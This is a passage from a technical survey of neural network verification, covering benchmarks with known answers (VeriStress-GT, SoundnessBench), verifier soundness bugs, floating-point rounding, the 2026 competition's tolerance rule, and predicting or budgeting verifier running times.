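These instances differ in structure from trained networks, though. Training would hardly ever produce two neurons with exactly opposite weights, let alone dozens of such pairs in one layer. In a fully connected network, each neuron of the added layer has only one or two nonzero weights, while a trained layer normally has few weights that are exactly 0. In Li and Nguyen's experiments, all the additional instability is in the first ReLU layer and comes from neurons that are not needed to compute the function. The instances therefore test how well a verifier handles redundancy. A low solve rate on them is weak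 evidence about the verifier's solve rate on trained networks with the same number of unstable neurons.

Networks are also rewritten in practice for other reasons. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of two-level lattice networks, which have several parallel computation paths. Many verifiers accept only fully connected networks, so the benchmark stacks the paths into one such network, with many weights equal to 0. This is one of many possible representations of the same network, and the measured times apply to this one.

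## Generated instances with known answers

A sat answer comes with an input that others can run through the network to check it, but an unsat answer does not. If every other verifier times out and no attack finds a violation, nobody can check an unsat answer by comparing it with other results. This happens mostly on hard instances, where a new proof would be the best sign of progress.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 2023 competition, where Marabou reported a proof for every vision-transformer instance and no participant found a violation in any. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. ReluSplitter doesn't help detect such errors, because its instances inherit their labels from the instances they are generated from.

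A benchmark can also use instances whose construction determines the answer. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr et al., 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, nine methods for generating robustness queries whose correct answer is unsat. SoundnessBench hides a violation in each test query, so the correct answer is sat.

### Exact radius

The most direct method computes the distance to the nearest violation. For each wrong label k, an optimizer finds the smallest distance t_k at which some input gives k at least as high a score as the correct label. The optimizer solves a mixed-integer program that describes the network exactly, with one yes/no variable per ReLU. The smallest t_k is the exact radius r*. Any box with a radius below r* contains no violations, since a violation inside it would make some t_k smaller than r*.

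In the absolute-value network from the first section, with the box centred at 0 and the property y < 1.5, r* is 1.5. If the box's radius is 0.999 times r*, the largest output is 1.4985, so the property holds by a margin of only 0.0015.

The 31 instances of this type have 50 inputs and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons each. Their radii range from half of r* to at least 99.99% of it. Larger networks would be hard to label this way, because finding r* is at least as hard as answering the query. The labels also depend on an optimizer that computes with rounded numbers, so a label could be wrong when the radius is very close to r*.

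### Pairs in which one neuron is always active

The recipe called MEAP (mutually exclusive activation patterns) needs no optimizer. It uses pairs of neurons with the inputs

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀),

where x₀ is the centre of the box, w a vector of weights and γ a small positive number. The two inputs always add up to 2γ, so at least one of them is γ or more. The larger of the two outputs is therefore at least γ for every x. The correct label's score is the minimum of these larger outputs over all pairs, and every other label scores 0, so the correct label always wins by at least γ.

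Both neurons in a pair are unstable if the box is large enough. With a single input x in [−1, 1], x₀ = 0, w = 1 and γ = 0.1, both z₁ and z₂ range from −0.9 to 1.1. Interval arithmetic allows both neurons to output 0 at once, which would make the score 0 and break the property.

The triangle relaxation handles one pair without a split because it still requires each output to be at least as large as its input. It fails on the minimum of r₁ and r₂, which ReLU networks compute as r₁ − ReLU(r₁ − r₂). If two such pairs depend on different inputs, r₁ − r₂ ranges from −1 to 1. When r₁ and r₂ are both 0.1, the relaxation allows the ReLU's output to be 0.5 instead of 0, which lowers the score to −0.4. Splitting on this ReLU fixes this, since the score then equals r₂ in one branch and r₁ in the other, and both are at least 0.1.

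With P pairs, P − 1 splits of this kind are enough if the verifier starts at the output and the network passes the earlier values forward exactly. For 128 pairs, the most in the study, that is 127 splits. A verifier that has looser bounds, or that starts with the 256 neurons inside the pairs, may need far more.

### Convex functions and corners

Troxell and colleagues give the correct label a score of 0 and every wrong label a score of the form h(x) − β, where h is a sum of ReLUs with non-negative weights. Such a sum is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so its largest value over a box is at a corner. They evaluate h at the corners and set β slightly above the largest value, so every wrong label scores below 0 throughout the box. A box with 100 inputs has 2^100 corners, too many to evaluate, so they make the scores depend only on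 a chosen subset of the inputs.

An example with two inputs in [−1, 1] is

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the four corners, h is 2, 2, 0 and 0, so it never exceeds 2. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4, and the triangle relaxation gives 3. With β = 2.5, a verifier that uses the triangle relaxation needs two splits to prove that h never exceeds β, which the four corner values already show. The 22 instances of this type have between 16 and 4,096 ReLUs in h.

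### The other recipes

- **Constant on the box:** the first layers turn each input x into t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b), which equals t whenever x is between a and b. The rest of the network, however large, always receives the same values.
- **Contracting layers:** each convolutional layer shrinks the difference between any two inputs by at least a fixed factor, and the correct label's lead is larger than the difference that remains.
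- **Paired biases:** the correct label's score is a positive constant plus terms of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b > c, which are never negative.
- **Attention:** two recipes, one for softmax attention and one for a linear variant, limit how far the output of an attention layer can move and give the correct label a larger lead than that.
- **Polynomial networks:** the activation raises its input to a fixed power. The recipe takes a point where two labels tie and places the box a known distance away from it.

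In the polynomial recipe, another part of the boundary between the labels could cross the box. Troxell and colleagues search numerically for such a crossing from 50 random starting points and discard the instance if they find one. Finding none makes the instance's answer very likely correct but doesn't prove it, so 22 of their 225 instances have no proven answer.

### Results on 225 instances

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on a server with 32 processor cores. The time limit was 600 seconds per instance, or 360 for the polynomial networks. A dash means the verifier could not process the networks.

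| Recipe | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Corners | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Constant on the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Contracting layers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
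| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |
| Total | 225 | 193 | 122 | 188 | 160 | 105 |

(A second table in the paper gives nnenum 102 instead of 105.)

Both unsupported networks and timeouts lower a tool's total. nnenum solved 47% of the set and α,β-CROWN solved 86%, but nnenum could process only three of the nine network types. On the 127 instances of those three types, nnenum, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each solved 105. The gap between nnenum's total and α,β-CROWN's comes from operations nnenum does not support, which a developer could add. PyRAT ran on the polynomial networks but solved none of those instances within the time limit.

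PyRAT and NeuralSAT rank in opposite order on MEAP and the exact-radius instances. PyRAT solved all 14 MEAP instances, in 21 seconds on average, while NeuralSAT solved 6. On the 31 exact-radius instances, NeuralSAT solved 27 and PyRAT 19. If we merged the two groups into one benchmark of 45 instances, PyRAT and NeuralSAT would each solve 33 and α,β-CROWN 32, and the solve rates would hide this difference. Running PyRAT on MEAP and NeuralSAT on the exact-radius instances would solve 41.

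So an instance that is hard for one solver can be easy for another, even when both are good overall, though the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. As with ReluSplitter, the gap between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT (13 against 6 on MEAP, 19 against 27 on exact radius) probably comes from how they search, since they use the same library to compute bounds. The hardware may also have affected the ranking, because both normally use a graphics processor.

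The reversals also occur on networks that are not artificial. On 90 instances with digit classifiers from an older competition benchmark, PyRAT came first with 47 solved. On 30 instances from Oval21, PyRAT solved 8, and Marabou came first with 20.

On the polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN solved 16 of the 18 instances with an even power in the activation, including one with power 22, but none of the four with powers 17, 19 and 21. NeuralSAT failed on the same four. The relaxation may be tighter for even powers because they are convex and odd powers are not, but four instances is a small sample and the paper does not discuss the pattern.

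A separate test on these networks varied how far the box stopped short of the known boundary point. α,β-CROWN solved all five instances at a distance of 0.005, four at 0.001 and one at 0.0001. The box was only 5% larger in each direction at 0.0001 than at 0.001. There were signs in the Reluplex robustness experiment that proofs take longer when a violation lies just outside the region, and this result supports that idea on a very different kind of network.

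Troxell and colleagues also describe each instance with a Difficulty Profile, five measurements that are meant to explain timeouts.

### False answers on robust instances

Every instance is robust, so each sat answer counts as an error. Marabou gave five, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. For instance, several verifiers reported violations when the radius was 0.999 times the exact radius.

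They found a more serious error with instances whose radius was larger than r*, so that a violation existed. A robustness query asks whether any of the wrong labels can win, which is a list of cases joined by "or". One popular verifier checked the cases in turn with an optimizer and returned the result of the last one. If an earlier case was satisfiable and the last was not, it answered unsat and so declared a vulnerable network safe. Its developers have corrected the error. (The paper withholds the verifier's name because of anonymous peer review.)

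### Networks with hidden violations

To reveal false proofs, SoundnessBench needs instances with violations that attacks miss. Robust instances can't reveal a false proof, because unsat is always the correct answer for them. Ordinary vulnerable instances seldom reveal one either, because most verifiers start with an attack such as PGD, which finds the violation before the verifier attempts a proof.

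Zhou and colleagues obtain them by training. For each network they draw random inputs with random labels. For ten of these inputs, they choose a point near a corner of the surrounding box, where every coordinate has moved by at least 98% of the perturbation radius, and assign it the wrong label. The training then pursues two goals:

1. The network should give the chosen point the wrong label. The training stops pushing once that label leads by 0.01, because a larger lead makes the point easier to find.
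2. The network should give the correct label to every input that a PGD attack tries. The training keeps the attack's results from the last 300 rounds, because learning to resist a new attack often undoes the resistance to earlier ones.

Both the 300-round memory and the limit on the lead are necessary. In a test on four settings, networks trained on only the newest attack had no hidden violations, while networks trained with the 300-round memory had an average of 5.8 to 10 out of ten. Without the limit on the lead, the average was at most 1.2.

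Finally, they attacked each network much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and a second collection of attacks, and removed every instance whose violation the attacks found. This left 206 hidden violations in 26 networks. The benchmark also contains 260 instances without a planted violation, so a developer can't assume that the correct answer is always sat.

The violations lie in very small regions. In one network with a perturbation radius of 0.5, they were on average 0.00026 away from a correctly labeled input.

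### The false proofs

Four verifiers took part, some in several versions. Three of them reported proofs for properties that are false:

| Network | Hidden violations | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, radius 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
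| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for splitting on neurons. When they split the input box instead, α,β-CROWN gave six false proofs on the second network and NeuralSAT gave three. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither supports the vision transformers.

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in the bound library they share. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of an image by its mean. The library assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap, and it computed wrong bounds without a warning when they did. The developers have fixed the bug. Checking verifiers against each other can miss errors in shared code, and these two leading tools agreed on ten false proofs for that reason.

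The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi. This version of Marabou reported a proof for every vision-transformer instance without a planted violation, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none. Without the planted violations in other instances, Marabou would have appeared to be far ahead of both.

A verifier that passes the benchmark may still contain errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input region and all bounds by a fixed fraction. On the four networks they tried, no false proof appeared until that fraction reached 26% to 50%. When they made the verifiers skip random subproblems, none appeared until the share skipped reached 38% to 45%.

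The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 60 instances and two networks. Ladner and colleagues suggest exploring the use of known answers in scoring for later competitions.

### Rounding

Some wrong answers come from rounding rather than programming errors. Most neural networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, so the result is rounded after every operation. This means (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c). Different machines and libraries add a layer's terms in different orders, and the usual network file doesn't specify which order to use.

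*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a property that holds for real numbers but fails in floating-point arithmetic. Over the real numbers, the activation function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A verifier that reasons about real numbers would correctly prove that the function never decreases, even though the program that computes it violates this property. According to the paper, such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that neural network verifiers produce.

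One response is to verify the program code instead of the idealized network. Manino and colleagues collected 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to whole networks, and determined the correct answers by construction or by testing every possible input. They then ran eight general-purpose software verifiers that account for rounding. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They also rarely handled more than one layer at a time. Treating rounding exactly therefore takes far too much computation at present for networks of the size used in the competition.

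### The tolerance rule of 2026

The competition has to decide whether a reported violation is real, and rounding makes this difficult near the boundary of the query's conditions. Earlier competitions accepted a violation if it met the conditions up to a small tolerance. But loosening the conditions can give a solution to a query that had none, so one tool could correctly report that no violation exists while another reported one that the competition accepted.

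Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026. The reported input must lie in the allowed region exactly. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program and compare the output with the query:

- If the output meets the conditions exactly, the sat answer is correct, and tools that answered unsat receive a penalty.
- If it misses them by at most 0.0001, the sat answer still earns full points, but nobody who answered unsat receives a penalty.
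- If it misses them by more, the sat answer is wrong.

The absolute-value network shows where the rule draws the line. The property is y < 1.5 and the exact radius is 1.5, so the correct answer is unsat in every row:

| Radius, as a share of the exact one | Largest output | Shortfall | A sat answer with this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.485 | 0.015 | Wrong |
| 0.999 | 1.4985 | 0.0015 | Wrong |
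| 0.9999 | 1.49985 | 0.00015 | Wrong |
| 0.99999 | 1.499985 | 0.000015 | Full points |

The shortfall depends on how steeply the scores change near the boundary, so in a flatter network a radius of 0.999 could already fall within the tolerance. The rule avoids penalizing correct proofs but still rewards some wrong sat answers. Ladner and colleagues call it a compromise and point out that the reference program also rounds, so the classification of a borderline input can depend on how the network is executed.

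The planted violations in SoundnessBench are less sensitive to rounding. Training aims for a lead of 0.01, 100 times the tolerance, so rounding is unlikely to explain the false proofs.

### Proofs that another program can check

Known answers help only on generated instances. For other queries, a verifier can support an unsat answer with a proof that a separate, simpler program checks. PICID and Marabou can produce such proofs.

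The proof follows the search tree. It lists the case splits and, for each final branch, gives multipliers that combine the branch's inequalities into a contradiction. In the absolute-value example with the query y ≥ 1.5, the branch with x ≥ 0 has y = x and x ≤ 1. Adding these to 1.5 ≤ y gives 1.5 ≤ 1, which is false. The other branch works the same way. The checker confirms that the branches cover all cases and that every sum is contradictory. It doesn't have to search, so exact fractions are practical even if the verifier used rounded numbers.

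Such a check could have exposed both programming errors described above. An unsat answer to a query with several cases needs a contradiction for every case, not just the last one. The wrong bounds for average pooling would also have failed the check, provided the checker derived its equations from the network file rather than the shared library.

The main drawback of these proofs is their size, because each final branch needs its own multipliers. On property 6 of the aircraft networks, Reluplex's search had up to 548,497 final branches. If each branch needed 1,000 eight-byte multipliers, the proof would be about 4.4 gigabytes. Tighter bounds shorten both the search and the proof.

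To produce proofs, developers must also make the verifier record a justification for every bound it uses and give the checker a rule for every type of layer and relaxation. Zhou and colleagues note that proof production is tied to a particular verifier and can't test the many other independently built ones. Ladner and colleagues mention mandatory proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal of the competition.

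Even a checked proof is about the function on real numbers that the network file describes. It doesn't cover the rounding in the program that runs the network.

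## Sixty thousand robustness tasks and the prediction of running time

Before the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries, 10,000 images for each classifier. Each query had a limit of 1,000 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 queries, or 4.99%, timed out.

All six networks came from certified training, which uses a verifier's bounds during training so that the finished network is easier to verify. The method combines interval arithmetic with ordinary training against attacks. For each dataset and perturbation radius, Kaulen trained a standard network, CNN-7, and a wider version of it. The last column of the table adds the timeouts to the proved images, which gives the largest share of images that could be robust.

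| Dataset and radius | Network | Correct without perturbation | Proved robust | Timeouts | Robust at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
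| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at radius 2/255 but barely changed them at 8/255, where they went from 134 to 132. The standard network for 8/255 timed out only a fifth as often as the one for 2/255, although a larger radius normally makes a given network harder to verify. Each network was trained for its own radius. Training for the larger radius probably had to rely more on interval bounds, which would leave more neurons stable and also explain the much lower accuracy at 8/255.

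The timeouts add computing time and also make it harder to compare the networks' robustness. At 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved fewer images robust for the wide network than for the standard one, but it found violations for about 11% of the images in both cases. The difference lies in the queries it left unresolved, so the wide network could still be the more robust of the two.

### How the times spread

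Kaulen sorted each network's queries by running time into four ranges: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, and timeouts. For the competition benchmark, he drew two queries per network from each of the first two ranges and three from each of the others, for 60 instances in all. Every network had queries in every range, so the slowest solved query on each network took at least ten times as long as the fastest. The competition report doesn't give the number of queries in each range.

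Timeouts make up 30% of this benchmark but only 5% of the original queries, so a solve rate on it has to be weighted by the size of each range before it applies to ordinary test images.

The 2,994 timeouts used about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. If the other 57,006 queries averaged 10 seconds each, they took less than seven days. The running time of such a job can thus depend mostly on a small share of its queries, which a user would like to identify in advance.

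### Why the cost is hard to know beforehand

For a robustness query, the margin at an input is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The smallest margin in the box would be a useful guide to difficulty, but knowing it would already answer the query, since the property holds exactly when that margin is positive. Sampling inputs gives only an upper bound, because the samples may miss the input where the margin is smallest. Even the exact value would not determine the running time, since ReluSplitter can slow a verifier down a hundredfold without changing any margin.

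The number of unstable neurons has a different drawback. It depends on the bounds, which the verifier recomputes after each split, so the initial number doesn't determine how many neurons will need splitting later.

Times on slightly easier instances can also mislead. Troxell and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN on polynomial networks with 100 inputs, five instances at each even power from 2 to 22. Up to power 16, it solved all of them, in about 8 seconds each. Then the timeouts began:

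| Power | Solved | Average time when solved | Ran to the 300-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 8.0 s | 0 |
| 18 | 4 | 8.5 s | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 9.5 s | 2 |
| 22 | 2 | 8.9 s | 3 |

The running times of the solved instances hardly rose, so they did not predict the timeouts. Network size did not help predict running time either. With the power fixed at 10, the average time stayed between 6 and 9 seconds when the number of inputs changed from 50 to 300 or the number of hidden neurons changed from 50 to 500.

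### Early choices and heavy tails

A verifier chooses its first splits with the least information about the problem, and a poor choice there affects the whole tree below. The order of the search matters too. Zhang and colleagues warn that a greedy order can keep a verifier away from the part of the tree that contains a violation, so they let their method visit less promising branches at random.

Research on SAT solvers suggests how large such effects can be. Around 2000, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues ran randomized backtracking solvers many times on the same problem. Many runs finished quickly, while others took thousands of times as long. The running times often had a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a run lasting longer than t falls only like a power of t:

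P(T > t) ≈ C · t^(−α).

A simple model shows how this can arise. Suppose each poor choice in a run doubles the work and is followed by another with probability p. A run with at least k poor choices then takes at least 2^k steps and occurs with probability p^k. With t = 2^k, the probability that a run takes at least t steps is t^(−α), where α = log₂(1/p). For p = 0.6, α is about 0.74. If a run can make at most 30 poor choices, the median running time is 2 steps, but the mean is about 710 because a few very long runs account for most of it.

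Kaulen's data can't show whether α,β-CROWN's running time on a single query has a heavy tail. He ran each query only once, so differences between queries can't be separated from random variation between runs of the same query. Testing this would require running one query with many random seeds and plotting the share of unfinished runs against time, with both axes logarithmic, so that a heavy tail would appear as a straight line.

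There are some hints that verification times are heavy-tailed. Restarts are the standard remedy for heavy tails in SAT solving, and they helped VeriStable solve more instances. Reluplex's times for finding violations were also very irregular. On unsat queries, a lucky order of branches usually doesn't help, but a lucky choice of neurons to split on can still shorten the proof.

### Five measurements of difficulty

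Troxell and colleagues' Difficulty Profile describes an instance without running a verifier on it. They sample points from the input box, some of them close to its boundary, and compute five quantities:

- **Minimum margin, M:** the smallest margin among the sampled points.
- **Relative gap, G:** (M − L) / (|M| + η), where L is the lower bound on the margin from interval arithmetic and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
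- **Unstable fraction, U:** the share of neurons that interval arithmetic leaves unstable.
- **Local-region complexity, A:** the logarithm of the number of different gradients of the margin at the sampled points, after rescaling and rounding.
- **Effective dimension, d:** the average of (Σ|gᵢ|)² / (Σgᵢ² + η), where g is the gradient of the margin. It is 1 if only one input matters and r if r inputs matter equally.

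For networks with smooth activations, U counts a neuron if its slope varies by more than a set amount over its interval.

On the absolute-value network with x in [−1, 1] and the property y < 1.5, the margin is 1.5 − |x|. If the sample includes an end point, M is 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives y an upper bound of 2, so L is −0.5 and G is 2. Both neurons are unstable, so U is 1. The gradient is either −1 or 1, so A is ln 2, or about 0.69. The network has one input, so d is 1.

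If the property is y < 1.05 instead, M falls to 0.05 and G rises to 20, while the other three stay the same. Measured by G, the query is ten times as hard, but the triangle relaxation still proves it without a split because it gives y ≤ 1. G measures the weakness of interval arithmetic, which a verifier with better bounds may not have.

### How well the profile explains timeouts

Each component reflects difficulty on some kinds of instance but not on others. The convex networks whose scores peak at the corners of the box have A = 0 and d close to 0, so they look simple by these two measures, but verifiers slow down or time out on them as G grows. Among the instances with pairs of neurons in which at least one is always active, the harder ones have large G, U and d.

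In the older benchmark of digit classifiers, the last 16 of the 90 instances have a G of at least 200,000, far above all the others. In Oval21, seven neighbouring instances have a d above 1,000, more than twice the highest value on the digit classifiers, and no more than two of the five verifiers proved any one of them. Troxell and colleagues attribute the first group's difficulty to loose bounds and the second's to the number of pixels that affect the margin.

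They also found that U has little effect on the rate of timeouts when d is small, so having many unstable neurons matters mainly when many inputs affect the margin. The ACAS Xu results fit this pattern. Those networks have five inputs, so d is at most 5, and the unstable neurons that ReluSplitter added hardly slowed α,β-CROWN.

Troxell and colleagues tried more than 20 other measurements before settling on these five. They dropped the number of parameters because it doesn't distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones. They also replaced the number of unstable neurons with the share of neurons that are unstable, which makes networks of different sizes easier to compare. But the share doesn't show how large the search could be, since 10 unstable neurons out of 20 give the same share as 1,000 out of 2,000.

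ReluSplitter provides a harder test of the profile. M, A and d depend only on the function that the network computes, so the rewrite doesn't change them if the sample stays the same. When it splits stably active neurons, interval arithmetic gives the same bounds as before, so G doesn't change either. Only U can change, and it may fall even when the number of unstable neurons rises. In Li and Nguyen's small example, 2 of 3 neurons are unstable before the rewrite and 4 of 7 after it, so U falls from 67% to 57%, because the new layer adds three stable neurons. In a layer where most neurons are stably active, U would rise. Two instances can therefore have almost the same profile and very different running times.

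The profile is more useful for explaining a group of timeouts than for predicting a single running time. Troxell and colleagues don't claim it contains everything needed to predict running time. They discarded many candidates for correlating weakly with running time or timeouts, so a fair test of the remaining five needs instances that weren't used to select them.

### Stopping hopeless runs

A user can save time by recognizing which runs will not finish, even without predicting exact running times. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, train models to predict timeouts from features of branch-and-bound instances, and stop a run early if a timeout is predicted. This reduced total running time by 64% on average, while the number of certified instances remained comparable.

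Predicting which queries will time out can save at most the time spent on them, and reaching that limit would require a perfect predictor that identified them immediately. In the set of 60,000 queries, the limit is 64% of the total time if the solved queries took 30 seconds on average, and 34% if they took 100 seconds.

Even if a predictor's error rates stay the same, its timeout predictions are less reliable on networks where timeouts are rarer. Suppose it flags 90% of the queries that would time out and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On the wide CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255, where 14.33% of queries time out, 94% of the flagged queries would be real timeouts. On the wide network for 8/255, where the rate is 1.32%, only 55% would be, so nearly half of the runs it stopped would have produced an answer. The error rates may also get worse on a new network, because it can be unlike any in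 the training data.

The simplest predictor is a shorter time limit, which assumes that any run unfinished by then will not succeed. In the test of polynomial networks with powers 18, 20 and 22, α,β-CROWN solved 9 of 15 instances, in less than 10 seconds on average, and the other six ran to the limit. A limit of 30 seconds would have cut the total running time from 1,925 to about 260 seconds with the same nine answers.

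On the polynomial networks in the main VeriStress-GT test, ten of α,β-CROWN's 16 proofs took less than 10 seconds, but the other six took between 30.5 and 34.9 seconds. The 30-second limit that looked ideal in the first test would have stopped all six before they finished. The setup may have differed between the two tests, although the easiest instances took about 8 seconds in both.

### Several solvers instead of one

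Another way to deal with uncertain running times is to run a portfolio of solvers on each query. If two solvers alternate on one machine, an answer takes at most about twice as long as the faster solver would need alone. Suppose one solver takes 5 seconds on half of the queries and 900 on the rest, and a second solver does the reverse. Either one alone averages 452.5 seconds, while the pair needs about 10 seconds for every query. If both solvers fail on the same queries, a portfolio only adds running time.

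In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tested how far verifiers complement one another. He ran eight complete verifiers, five on CPUs and three on GPUs, on 79 networks from the research literature, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images per network. The experiments took about 17 years of computing time. All verifiers ran with their default settings, since most users would not know how to tune them.

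Of 2,500 queries about ReLU digit classifiers, at least one of the three GPU verifiers solved 2,308, but all three solved only 948. A single weak tool can cause such a gap, so König also calculated each tool's marginal contribution, which is how many fewer instances a portfolio would solve without it. He concludes that the leading verifiers strongly complement one another. He found the same in the results of the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other did not.

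The best choice also depends on the type of network. On the ReLU digit classifiers, the five CPU tools together solved 1,913 queries, fewer than the GPU tools. On 600 queries about digit classifiers with the tanh activation, the CPU tool VeriNet solved 556, while the two GPU tools that could handle these networks together solved 319. Adding VeriNet to those two gains at least 237 answers.

A program that picks one solver per query avoids running several, but it has to predict which one will succeed. A rule learned only from the ReLU networks would favour the GPU tools and choose badly on the tanh networks. Running two different solvers side by side is slower than always choosing the best one, but it is less sensitive to such errors.

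Differences in hardware complicate the comparison. König notes that a GPU-based tool uses the whole graphics processor for one query, while many copies of a CPU-based tool can run at once, each on a different query. A tool that takes ten times as long per query can still finish a large job sooner if 16 copies run in parallel, although this doesn't speed up any single query.

### Estimating a search from a sample

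Running time is easier to predict when a query consists of many similar parts. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies queries in which at most ε pixels of an image may change, each by any amount. With ε = 5, a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels, too many to check one by one.

Their verifier starts with larger groups of cases. One group might contain every change to pixel v and at most four others. There are 784 of these groups, one per pixel, and together they cover every way of changing five pixels. If the bounds can't prove a group safe, the verifier splits it by choosing a second pixel, then a third, and so on. If the bounds still fail once it has chosen all five pixels, it passes the case to an exact optimizer. It can also handle larger sets of pixels together.

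The verifier could skip the first stage and start with the 306,936 pairs of pixels. Which start is faster depends on how many single-pixel groups pass. If 90% pass, starting with single pixels takes 784 checks plus 783 for each of the 78 or so groups that fail, about 62,000 in total. If only 10% pass, it takes about 550,000 checks (before removing duplicates), so starting with pairs is better. FocusBranch samples groups at each stage to measure the share that passes and the time per check. A small sample is enough to tell 10% from 90%. FocusBranch then chooses the plan with the lowest predicted time.

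When five pixels could change, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate instances on fully connected networks, taking 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, taking 151 seconds. The strongest earlier verifier verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively. The gains come from both the new way of grouping cases and the planning.

One could also sample the search tree of an ordinary verifier. In a method Donald Knuth described in 1975, one follows a random path from the root to a leaf and, if the leaf is at depth k, estimates that the tree has 2^k leaves. The path reaches each leaf at depth k with probability 2^(−k), so the estimate is correct on average. But if one branch of each of the first ten splits fails immediately, and the last remaining branch leads to a full tree with 20 more levels, the whole tree has about a million leaves and only one path in 1,024 reaches the large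 part. A sample of 100 paths would miss that part with probability 91%, and in that case no path would give an estimate above 1,024 leaves.

In FocusBranch's problem, a sample can also miss a rare hard group. But the verifier has a full list of the groups at a given stage before it starts, so it can sample them evenly. In an ordinary search, most of the subproblems don't exist until the verifier has made its earlier splits.

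### What a user can budget

The same reasoning applies to a job with thousands of queries. The time for one query may be unpredictable, while the share that times out is easy to estimate from a pilot run. For N queries with a limit of L seconds, if a share p times out and the others take m seconds on average, the total is

N · (p · L + (1 − p) · m).

A pilot of 300 random queries on the wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255 would have produced about 43 timeouts, enough to estimate the timeout rate to within about four percentage points. The timeouts alone would have taken around 12 hours. If a pilot of 300 queries has no timeouts, the true rate is probably below 1%.

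The pilot has to use the same network, property, machine and solver as the main job. For 10,000 queries on the standard network for 2/255, the timeouts take 7.6 days. Using that rate for the wide version would underestimate the time needed by nine days.

A pilot also helps to set the time limit. The user can record how many queries are still open after 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds and compare the extra answers with the extra time. If hardly any run finishes between 100 and 1,000 seconds, a limit of 100 seconds loses few answers. The pilot cannot show how many queries would finish after its own limit. Raising the limit on the wide network from 1,000 to 2,000 seconds could add up to 16.6 days, and the data do not show how many of its 1,433 open queries would finish in that time.

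The average running time from a pilot run is little help when one particular query must be answered, such as whether an aircraft controller satisfies a safety property. The user can set a deadline and run different solvers in parallel, but should also plan for a timeout.

A branch-and-bound verifier that times out can still provide a useful bound. It always has a valid bound for every open subproblem, and the worst of these holds for the whole region. Suppose the property requires an aircraft network's score to stay below 1,500, and the worst open bound at the deadline is 1,580. The verifier has then proved that the score never exceeds 1,580, which may be good enough if the threshold was set conservatively. The result is less useful for a classifier, because a worst bound of −0.2 on the margin proves that no wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by more than 0.2, but the label may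 still change.

For robustness, the user can also start with a small radius and increase it. For one point in the Reluplex experiment, an hour was enough for a proof at radius 0.05 but not at 0.1, so a user who tried only 0.1 would have had no proof after that hour.
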